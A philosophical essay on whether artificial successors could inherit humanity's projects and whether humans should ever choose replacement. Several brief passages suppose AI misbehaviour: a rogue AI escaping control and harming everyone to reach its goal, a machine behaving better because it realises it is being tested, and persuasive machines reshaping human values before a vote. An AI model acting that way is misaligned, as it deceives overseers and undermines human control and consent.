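Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that the plan to build successor robots accepts extinction too quickly, when people could put the same effort into preventing it. Erler does grant that it might be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, don't want anyone to hasten extinction. They compare the robots to an insurance policy and answer that people can build them while also working on prevention. But the two efforts would compete for engineers, and work on the robots would have to start before anyone was sure that prevention had failed.

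The policy may not cover an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of finished successors might be able to defeat it. Erler replies that machines capable of protecting the successors from a rogue system should also be able to protect people. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue system might itself be a successor of sorts, since humans made and taught it. Erler finds this unlikely, because a system that was designed purely as a tool and gave everybody cancer to find a cure faster would probably have none of the qualities they hope for.

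Life insurance pays out after the policyholder dies, so it needs a beneficiary. If the robots are unconscious, it is hard to say who would benefit. Erler considers whether the beneficiaries could be humans themselves. If something counts as a memory or a desire because of what it does, not how it feels, a robot could continue a person's mental life without experiencing anything. That person might then survive human extinction and go on gaining knowledge and finishing projects.

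Erler does not find this persuasive. He expects that few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. A mother might agree to sleepwalk through a job if the wages fed her children, but then somebody would benefit. Erler also doubts there would be much value in a world where programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, kept improving at every art and science with no conscious observer.

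Lavazza and Vilaça concede much of this. They say that a "perfect zombie", which carries out orders without consciousness, might be the best machine for saving humanity but would not preserve the value that human beings have. They hope instead for robots that would look after our heritage and create new life capable of consciousness. They also mention the possibility of a hybrid of digital devices and brain organoids, small models of the brain grown in a laboratory.

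The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether any value could emerge from such successors. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the robots would be "active witnesses" to what humans had done and would also help to bring back conscious life. But a machine without experience could only hold a record of what humans had done, without being aware of it. Glannon also raised the possibility that the robots would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça respond by citing an experiment by Mei and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire, and its behaviour in tests of trust and fairness, closely resembled those of randomly sampled people. This is evidence of how well a machine can imitate us, but an unconscious machine might do equally well.

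Glannon's most interesting worry is that the robots might lack the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to go wrong. Lavazza and Vilaça, who want successors without some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies, reply that the robots would need enough freedom to cope with a changing environment, so nobody could predict how they would turn out. But something can be unpredictable without making choices, as the weather is. For a robot's actions to be its own in Korsgaard's sense, it would have to be able to reject its motives, even good ones.

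### Three machines that might outlive us

Korsgaard's paper does not discuss successors, and she might not accept the results of applying her ideas to these robots. Her account suggests five conditions for an heir. It would have to reflect on its reasons and need to value itself. It would have to make claims of right and be bound by the claims of others. It would also have to count human history as its own and take up at least some of the ends that people had pursued. Someone can count a history as their own without taking up the ends pursued in it. A German born in 1990, for example, may think of the Nazi period as part of her own country's history and therefore feel responsible for making sure that nothing like it happens again.

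Suppose one of the last people is an astronomer, Marta, who has spent forty years cataloguing stars that vary in brightness. Three kinds of machine might outlive her.

- The imitator has Marta's voice, jokes and working habits. It adds to her catalogue every night and talks fondly about her grandmother's kitchen, but it experiences nothing.
- The newcomer is conscious, thinks about how to live, and respects others' rights. It spends its time inventing intricate games and is about as interested in human beings as most people are in trilobites.
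- The inheritor is also conscious and thinks about how to live. It grew up among the last people and says that "we" invented writing and that "we" ruined the climate. It has taken over the catalogue because it thinks the work is worth doing.

| Condition | Imitator | Newcomer | Inheritor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects on its reasons | Appears to | Yes | Yes |
| Needs to value itself | No | Yes | Yes |
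| Can bind and be bound by rights | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Counts human history as its own | Only in what it says | No | Yes |
| Takes up human ends | Only in what it does | No | Yes |

Language models can already discuss their reasons at length, but experiments have found that a model's written reasoning does not always cause the action it selects (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, *Artificial Persons*, 2026). Better engineering might solve this problem, and the imitator would then actually be checking its motives. It still wouldn't need to think well of itself as people do, because it couldn't feel pleasure in others' respect or despair at being worthless.

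The catalogue would also lose its purpose. Marta may have a stake in it that outlasts her, like the author who ran into the fire for his novel. But she made it for astronomers, and nobody would ever wonder about the entries the imitator added.

The newcomer's life could be good for the newcomer, and on the welfare explanation every happy century of it would count. Yet nothing Marta cared about would continue. From Korsgaard's point of view, the newcomer would be fortunate, but it would come after humanity without being a continuation of it.

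Only the inheritor meets all five conditions. It can say "we" about human history even though no ancestor of its own invented anything, just as an Indian citizen whose parents came from Peru can say that "we" won independence in 1947. She became part of that history by joining a country that accepted her, and the inheritor grew up with people who could accept it in the same way. If engineers had left it switched off until a century after the last death, it could still have learned our history from an archive and admired us, but no one would have been alive to accept it.

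If "we" could include a later species, it could also include a machine inheritor, even though the machine is not *Homo sapiens*. But many of the last humans might feel that their own "we" included only humans, whatever the inheritor said.

### Could Kant's federation admit machines?

Kant had only human claimants in mind, but his reasons for a common court apply to the inheritor as they do to uploaded minds. If it wanted a hillside for its solar panels and Marta wanted the same hillside for her telescope, they would need a court to decide between them. Kant also wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent, so he did not think citizens had to be especially good.

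Kant gives everyone the right to freedom by virtue of their humanity, but by "humanity" he often means the capacity to set one's own ends, and he thought that morality applied to all rational beings, not just human ones. His wording therefore gives a critic little reason to exclude a machine that sets its own ends. There is more reason to exclude a machine that only pursues what its makers want, because its vote might just be a second vote for them.

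Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion from the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls counts someone as a person, for political purposes, if she has a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what makes life worthwhile. A sense of justice lets her understand fair terms of cooperation and keep to them even when breaking them would benefit her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience. They don't think present AI systems have both capacities, and they expect a future system would have them only if people deliberately designed it that way.

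They also suggest testing a machine's sense of justice by placing it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, to see whether it keeps to the same principles. They acknowledge that a clever machine might realise it was being tested and behave better than usual.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would accept some machines as persons, but they don't think these artificial persons should simply have the same rights as people. A machine doesn't need health care, though it may need maintenance, and it might be able to split into duplicates and merge again. They would rather work out afresh what different kinds of person owe one another.

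The federation could therefore admit the inheritor. But it would have to admit the newcomer for the same reasons, since citizens keep their rights even if they have no interest in history. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, it might even have to admit an unconscious machine that had both of Rawls's capacities. An heir has to do more than obey common laws, so Kant's argument about who must live under them doesn't settle who counts as an heir.

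Whether the federation could survive us also depends on when it is founded. If humans founded it and admitted machines as citizens, it could outlive the last human and remain the same federation, just as the British state has outlived everyone who was alive in 1835. If machines founded one after our extinction, it would be a new state, even if they copied our constitution word for word.

### Does autonomy need consciousness?

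An unconscious machine could have Rawls's capacities only if it could govern itself without experiencing anything. Mogensen discusses whether this is possible in an interview recorded in December 2025 for Qureshi and Wiblin's podcast. He suggests that if a being can reflect on its goals and direct its own life, we might have a duty not to interfere with it, even if nothing could benefit or harm it.

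Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is. Many, following Harry Frankfurt, think it requires desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want chocolate cake. Some add that an autonomous person must have reasonably consistent beliefs and desires, or a past free from certain kinds of manipulation. If somebody used tiny robots to rewire a man's brain and give him alien values, he might pursue those values intelligently and still not be autonomous.

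Experience is not among these requirements, but Mogensen suspects that autonomy may depend on it indirectly. A rational agent's beliefs need justification, and conscious experience may provide it. Marta's belief that a star has dimmed, for example, rests on what she has seen. But some philosophers think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and they could say that a good sensor can justify beliefs as well as an eye can.

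Consciousness would not be enough by itself either. Mogensen describes a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness, and doubts that it has any moral claim on us. If the imitator had only this experience while it updated the catalogue, it would hardly be a better heir. But Mogensen agrees with Chalmers that it would be wrong to kill "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings with intellectual and moral desires but no emotions, for a trivial benefit. A Vulcan astronomer might want to be a good astronomer and judge that it was not one yet. An heir might therefore be able to value itself without human feelings, although it is unclear whether a Vulcan would need to value itself.

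The inheritor may not meet the requirement about manipulation, because the people who trained it wanted it to say "we". Mogensen does not know whether training an AI system is manipulation in the relevant sense, and he points out that parents also instil values in their children. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly compare training to upbringing, which limits the ways of life that people find appealing. People can still revise their idea of a good life, and a machine might be able to do the same.

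If that is the right standard, the inheritor's "we" is its own only if the inheritor could stop saying it. Designers who wanted to guarantee that their successors would continue human projects would have to remove this ability, and would end up with something closer to the imitator. The last people could teach and persuade heirs who kept the ability, as parents do, but couldn't be sure that those heirs would continue the projects.

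Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that, on some theories of welfare, things could be good for an autonomous machine even if it were unconscious, because these theories include achievements and satisfied desires that nobody feels. They add that Rawls bases a citizen's standing on her authority over her own ends, not on her welfare. An artist may care only about his work and not about his happiness, and it would be paternalistic to tell him that he was wrong about his own good. They think it would be just as paternalistic to say this to a machine because it lacked sentience.

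But this assumes there is somebody to overrule, which the sceptic doubts. Rawls's conception of the person also has a different purpose, which is to let citizens who disagree about the nature of minds live together without settling the argument first. That is sensible while people and machines share a planet, because excluding a machine could mean denying a person her rights. The last people, however, want to know whether life will be good for anyone after they die, and Rawls's conception deliberately leaves that open. If a machine had autonomy but no welfare, others would have a reason to leave it alone, but its existence would not be good for anybody.

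### Comfort for the last people

Marta might take great comfort in the imitator in her last years, listening to it explain the catalogue in her own voice and imagining it at the telescope after her death. If she believed it would enjoy the work, she would be mistaken, and her comfort would be like that of Scheffler's researchers, who took a drug that made them believe births were about to resume. If she knew it was unconscious and still liked to think of it running, she would be no more deceived than people who choose inscriptions for their own gravestones. Either way, the comfort would be a real benefit to her, but it would end when she died.

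She might not be able to tell which kind of machine she had. Schneider and Turner devised a test for machine consciousness that involves asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its body and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation. Lavazza and Vilaça note that advanced language models could easily pass unless their makers restricted their training, presumably because the models have learned from so much human writing on these subjects. The last people might therefore die hopeful but without knowing whether the machines they left behind were conscious.

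In Ishiguro's novel, Josie recovers, so Klara never has to replace her. Klara later concludes that she would have failed, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her, not in Josie herself. If Klara is right, the imitator could reproduce everything about Marta except what made her irreplaceable to her friends. The inheritor might keep some of that, because it knew her and could miss her.

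The newcomer might give Marta no comfort, since it would have no interest in her or her stars. Its life could still go well for centuries after her death. If she cared only that somebody would be happy, she could be glad about this, but she would not be leaving her work to it.

The inheritor could comfort Marta and have a life worth living, but it would be the hardest of the three to justify making. Its builders would create someone who needed to think well of itself and leave it on a ruined planet, partly so that their own work would still have a point. If energy ran short and the machines began to fight over it, the inheritor could reasonably ask why anyone had made it. Its builders would have a good answer only if they had expected it to have a good life and had left it free to give up the catalogue.

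## Replacing humanity by choice

Marta's generation built its successors because humanity was going to die out anyway. Some philosophers and technologists think humanity should let artificial successors replace it even if it could survive, provided the successors would live better lives.

### An argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives an argument that comes to five steps:

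1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and would do more good if people spent them on artificial creatures instead of human beings.
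4. We should make the lives of future people much better whenever this would cost us relatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and give them the resources. He does not want anyone to die early or to have replacement forced on them. People would have artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He allows that people may have a right to have human children, and says only that replacement would be the good and decent thing to do.

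Many people would reject step 1 because they think machines cannot be conscious or that nobody could ever be sure they were. Shiller considers these objections very reasonable, especially the doubt about whether we could know. But he thinks relying on them is precarious for anyone who strongly dislikes his conclusion, because a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt without resolving the moral question.

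An objection to step 2 is that lives without failure or struggle would be shallow. Shiller agrees that obstacles can make a life better, but thinks it would be remarkable if humans happened to have just the right ones. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. If some imperfections are good, designers could include them. We might instead try to perfect humans, but he expects this to be harder than starting again, and perfected humans would still need a lot of food and space.

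Korsgaard's views suggest an objection to step 3. If a horse isn't missing out on opera, then people aren't missing out on whatever joys an artificial mind might have, and it is unclear what it means to call that mind's life better than ours. Shiller could answer that he is only repeating complaints people make about their own lives, such as arthritis and early death. But if the test is how well a life goes by the standards of the creature living it, a healthy, well-fed cat may do better than most people, and nobody thinks cats should replace us.

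Shiller defends step 4 by comparing it with a duty that most people accept, the duty not to keep heating the planet for a little extra comfort now. That would be wrong even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so the people who suffered from the heat would not otherwise have existed. Suppose one energy policy leads to a population whose lives are worth 5 each, and another to an equally large population of different people whose lives are worth 8. Nobody exists under both policies, so neither choice raises or lowers anyone's well-being. If choosing the first policy is wrong, it must be because that policy is the worse of the two, whether we call the choice harming the future or failing to benefit it.

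The principle of neutrality doesn't offer an easy way to reject Shiller's argument. Someone who thinks that adding happy people makes the world no better can still think that, if somebody is going to exist, it's better for that somebody to be happy. This applies to Shiller's proposal because neither the human children he wants to replace nor their replacements exist yet. Neutrality would stop him only from counting it as a gain that the same resources could support a larger number of artificial creatures.

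Step 5 is doubtful. Shiller says the last humans need not despair, because they would have one another and their artificial children for company. But Scheffler's last generation also lost the prospect that anyone would carry on what they cared about, and Shiller requires only that successors live well, not that they take any interest in our affairs. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that robots with a mix of human and nonhuman qualities could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. His argument supports having artificial children but doesn't show that we should stop having human ones.

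Even if all five steps are true, they make a much weaker case for extinction than they seem to. Suppose the earth could support either ten billion humans, with lives worth 6 each, or a hundred billion artificial creatures, with lives worth 9 each.

| Use of the earth | Humans | Artificial creatures | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 billion | None | 60 billion |
| Humans keep 1 per cent | 100 million | 99 billion | 891.6 billion |
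| Artificial creatures only | None | 100 billion | 900 billion |

Leaving humans 1 per cent of the earth would still secure 99 per cent of the gain from replacing them. Shiller allows that a token number of people could remain in small communities for the sake of diversity. A hundred million people is far more than a token number, and they could sustain universities, orchestras and a tradition of writing novels. They would also protect against a mistake in step 1, because life would still be good for somebody if the artificial creatures turned out to experience nothing. A person who cares only about the total will want the last 8.4 billion units as well, but anyone who gives human survival much weight in itself can stop short of extinction.

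### Who wants an AI successor

Some people who work on artificial intelligence now support the idea. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to think about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. He compares consciousness to a flame that humanity carries for now, and asks whether we should let AI carry it instead if AI could take it further and experience kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" for ever.

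The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but attendance did not imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. According to Vox, Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Supporters of succession give different reasons for it. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence, and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A researcher at a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would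 in some sense live on. That is a weak sort of inheritance, since the newcomer could have learned to talk by reading Marta's diaries and still have had no interest in her stars.

Others want something short of replacement. A biologist at the same event hoped that people would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to do so. Vox also counts prominent investors among the movement's allies, such as Marc Andreessen, who listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints". This is poor evidence of how many people support succession, because a person can want faster progress in AI without wanting humanity to die out. A better-known example of support for succession is Google co-founder Larry Page, who in 2015 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over.

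*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about the risks of AI, records four speakers who argue that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died. Five argue that superintelligent AI would help people deal with threats to their existence. Neither argument is a reason to prefer machines to people. The first treats machines as a backup that nobody should want to need, like Lavazza and Vilaça's insurance policy.

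Polls on AI suggest, indirectly, that most people are a long way from wanting a successor. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 per cent of Americans favour strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25 per cent favour minimal regulation. Half say they are worried about AI, as do 48 per cent of daily users. The share who say they are angry about it rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. These answers concern the AI that people know, and do not show what they would think of a successor they believed to be conscious, kind and happier than themselves.

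### Important to the universe, or important to us

Faggella's cosmic questions seem to depend on a point of view from which it matters who carries the flame. Bernard Williams denies that such a point of view exists. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that people who feel insignificant beside the vastness of space make much the same mistake as people who think the universe revolves around them. They think human activities have failed a test of cosmic importance, but there is no such test. In his view, human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, but they are important to us.

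On this view, a person who favours humans can say that they matter more than other creatures to her and her listeners, who are also human. She need not claim that they matter more from every point of view. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this preference speciesism and regard it as a prejudice like racism.

Williams distinguishes favouring humans from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they generally made further claims, such as that black people were less intelligent, because skin colour alone did not look like a reason to deny anyone the vote. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, however, we send help without asking what they are capable of, because their being human is already a reason to help. Williams admits that this could just show how deep the prejudice goes. But a critic who would judge each creature by its rationality or self-awareness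 has to explain why those qualities matter, and the best answer may be that they too matter to us.

He then imagines benevolent aliens arriving. Some might be hideous, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live very close to us. Others might be pleasant to look at and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. In the hardest case, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone.

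Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to the species. He thinks we already have this ethical idea but rarely need to state it, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply. A collaborator who objected to the final plan could not be sure he wasn't giving in to the prejudice he had rejected. Williams thinks the only question left to ask then is "Which side are you on?"

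Singer replies, "I'm on the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could conclude that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were the only way, he thinks we should reject the instinct to defend our own species. Grau defends Williams but admires Singer's candour, and doubts that argument will ever fully reconcile the two sides. Singer's answer assumes that we can work out what is right without relying on a specifically human outlook, which Williams disputes.

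Refusing Shiller's proposal is easier to justify than resisting the aliens. The aliens already exist, so if we fight them off, we may deprive them of something they need. Shiller's creatures will exist only if we make them, and most people don't think we wrong a merely possible person by not creating her. We can therefore decline to replace ourselves without putting our interests above anyone else's. That would change once conscious machines existed, because they could ask us to justify how we treat them and might be loyal to their own kind.

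### Human bodies

Anyone who defends loyalty to humanity has to say who counts as human. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's critics, objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines us discovering that half the people we know have bodies made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects we would hardly mind. Grau answers that this counts only against the biologist's idea of a species, and that the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, would include our silicon neighbours.

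Grau's answer defends Williams's view, but it also strengthens the case for some artificial successors. If someone can be human in the everyday sense without having human cells, then the inheritor, which grew up among people and says "we" about their history, might count as human too, although the newcomer would not. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to reject some artificial successors but not others.

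Finneron-Burns defines humanity more strictly, as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, the survival of intelligent life without any humans would be no better than human extinction. She recognises that she then has to explain why bodies matter, given that machines might think, create and flourish as well as we do. Following Williams, she answers that we feel a kinship with our own kind.

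Finneron-Burns defines when humanity has ended, but her definition doesn't imply that every ending is equally bad. A man has good reason to want his children to survive him, even though he will be dead either way. Someone could likewise think it better to leave behind a civilisation of happy machines than an empty planet, while agreeing with Finneron-Burns that humanity would be gone in both cases.

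Sauchelli accepts that people may feel this kinship, but objects that it shouldn't guide practical choices, such as which policies to adopt, unless there is a strong enough reason for it to matter to us. This demand is fair, because people have felt strong kinship with their own race or class and defended terrible policies because of it.

### A preference for one's own family

Some opponents of succession answer by comparing humanity to a family. A woman prefers her brother to a stranger with the same qualities, and would refuse to let anyone sterilise her relatives to make room for kinder and cleverer people. Her reason is that she loves them, and she would find it strange to be asked for another. She need not think her family is better than others, or that anyone else should prefer it.

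The comparison answers Sauchelli only in part. A mother may read bedtime stories to her own son and not to the boy next door, but if she is a judge, she may not favour her son in court. Policies seem more like court rulings than bedtime stories. But favouritism in court is wrong because it cheats somebody with an equal claim. If a government decided not to replace its citizens with artificial ones, nobody would have such a claim, because the artificial citizens would not exist. The comparison therefore supports keeping humanity going much better than it supports treating conscious machines badly once we have made them.

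It also counts against another of Shiller's arguments. Shiller extends Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, and he thinks it seems to favour artificial children. But suppose a clinic offered a healthy couple a stranger's embryo that was likely to grow into a slightly happier person than any child of their own. Most people would think the couple free to refuse, and few would think less of them for it. Wanting a child of their own is an ordinary part of wanting a family.

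Defenders of this view usually make an exception for slow change. They can accept that our distant descendants will be very different from us, as we are from our apelike ancestors, if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the change, and if there is no moment when one group replaces another. They also value each generation for its own sake, not just as a step towards something better.

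The exception is attractive, but it permits very large changes. If each of a thousand generations approved a small alteration, the last might differ from us as much as Shiller's creatures would. If we and they could see each other, we might be equally horrified. Someone who accepts this outcome after a thousand steps, but not after one, must care about how the successors came to replace us as well as what they are like.

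In *Species Identity*, the philosopher Adam Morton (2018) doubts that descent is what matters. He imagines future humans who torture children as an art form and think us too primitive to count as their own kind. He thinks we should help a rival species against them, even one unrelated to us, if it supported what we cared about most. In his view, who counts as "us" depends on shared values and on each side identifying with the other.

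Morton also expects admirable successors to disagree with us on some points, because they would have thought more deeply than we can. If their values were developments of ours, he would defer to their better judgement and make sacrifices to leave them a suitable planet. But it is hard to tell a development of our values from a departure from them. Williams's managerial aliens also believe they have thought things through, and they could describe the loss of our culture as progress towards the peace we had always wanted.

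### Who may decide

If it matters that each generation endorses the change, part of the objection to replacement may be about who chooses it. Korsgaard does not discuss succession, but her idea of a collective agent suggests a position between Shiller's and Finneron-Burns's, on which replacement need not be wrong in itself but a few people's choice would not be humanity's. A company has not decided to sell itself if its finance director sells it without asking the board. Similarly, humanity would not have decided to step aside if a few laboratories built successors that took over the earth, however admirable the successors were.

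Kant's argument about property supports this. People who handed the earth to successors would be doing to everyone what Ana did to Bram when she fenced off the meadow. Even if the successors took excellent care of the earth, that would not excuse the handover.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, help explain what the rest of humanity would lose. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and apply this to groups as well as individuals. A group can lose the ability to set goals if it ceases to exist or if its members can't come together to choose any. By this definition, humanity would lose control if it died out, even if its successors achieved everything people had hoped for.

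Shiller recommends replacement as something for us to do as a species, and rules out imposing it on people against their wishes. But humanity has no procedure for making decisions about its common affairs, so it may already be unable to set such a goal. Until something like Kant's federation exists, nobody has the authority to make this choice for everyone.

Humanity never collectively decided to continue, as a supporter of succession might point out. But continuing doesn't require anyone to decide for everyone else, because people have children for their own reasons. Each generation also leaves the next free to choose differently, whereas extinction would leave no humans to reconsider.

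Replacement could also happen without anyone deciding on it. The Cornish language died out this way over several centuries, as more and more parents spoke English to their children, until no native Cornish speakers were left. If most couples one day preferred artificial children, humanity could disappear in the same way. Objections to usurpers would not apply, because nobody would have seized humanity's place. People who regretted the loss could still say that humanity had let it happen without deciding to, and that a body able to act for everyone should at least have discussed it.

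To see how much of the objection is about who decides, suppose that a just world federation holds a vote. After years to think about it, with good information and no pressure, all of the world's adults vote to have only artificial children. The complaint that a few people have imposed their choice on everyone else no longer applies, though Kaczmarek and Beard would say that even a unanimous decision could wrong the dead.

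Many people will still feel that something terrible has happened. If so, they value more than collective choice. They may love human beings as such, as Finneron-Burns suggests, or want particular projects to continue. Unanimity doesn't lessen the loss of human beings, and the projects will continue only if the successors take them up. Similarly, if a man freely decides to burn his diaries, his friends may still be right to regret it even though he has a perfect right to do so.

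A unanimous vote for replacement could either continue the collective agent or end it, depending on the terms. The federation could admit the successors as citizens, educate them and let them take over its offices one at a time, and the agent might then outlive its human members. Or the federation could dissolve itself and leave the planet to whoever came next. Kant's islanders did something similar when they agreed to scatter across the world, and he did not think they wronged anyone by leaving.

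How everyone came to agree would also matter. The second kind of alien in Williams's story painlessly removes people's prejudices, and might remove their attachment to humanity too. If persuasive machines did this before the vote, the result would show only that the persuasion had worked. People would need to reach their decision by reasoning they could recognise as their own, which is hard to guarantee if their possible successors also teach and advise them.

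A real vote almost certainly would not be unanimous. If 99 per cent of eight billion people chose replacement, 80 million would not have, as many as would survive the war that kills 99 per cent of people in Parfit's example. Shiller would not force them to give up having children, so they could keep humanity going indefinitely. Requiring consent would therefore be much more likely to lead to coexistence than to extinction. But coexistence might not last. In the world where humans keep 1 per cent of the earth, artificial citizens outnumber them by almost a thousand to one and could vote to put that land to better use. The remaining humans would need rights that no majority could take away, and would have to secure them before artificial citizens became the majority.
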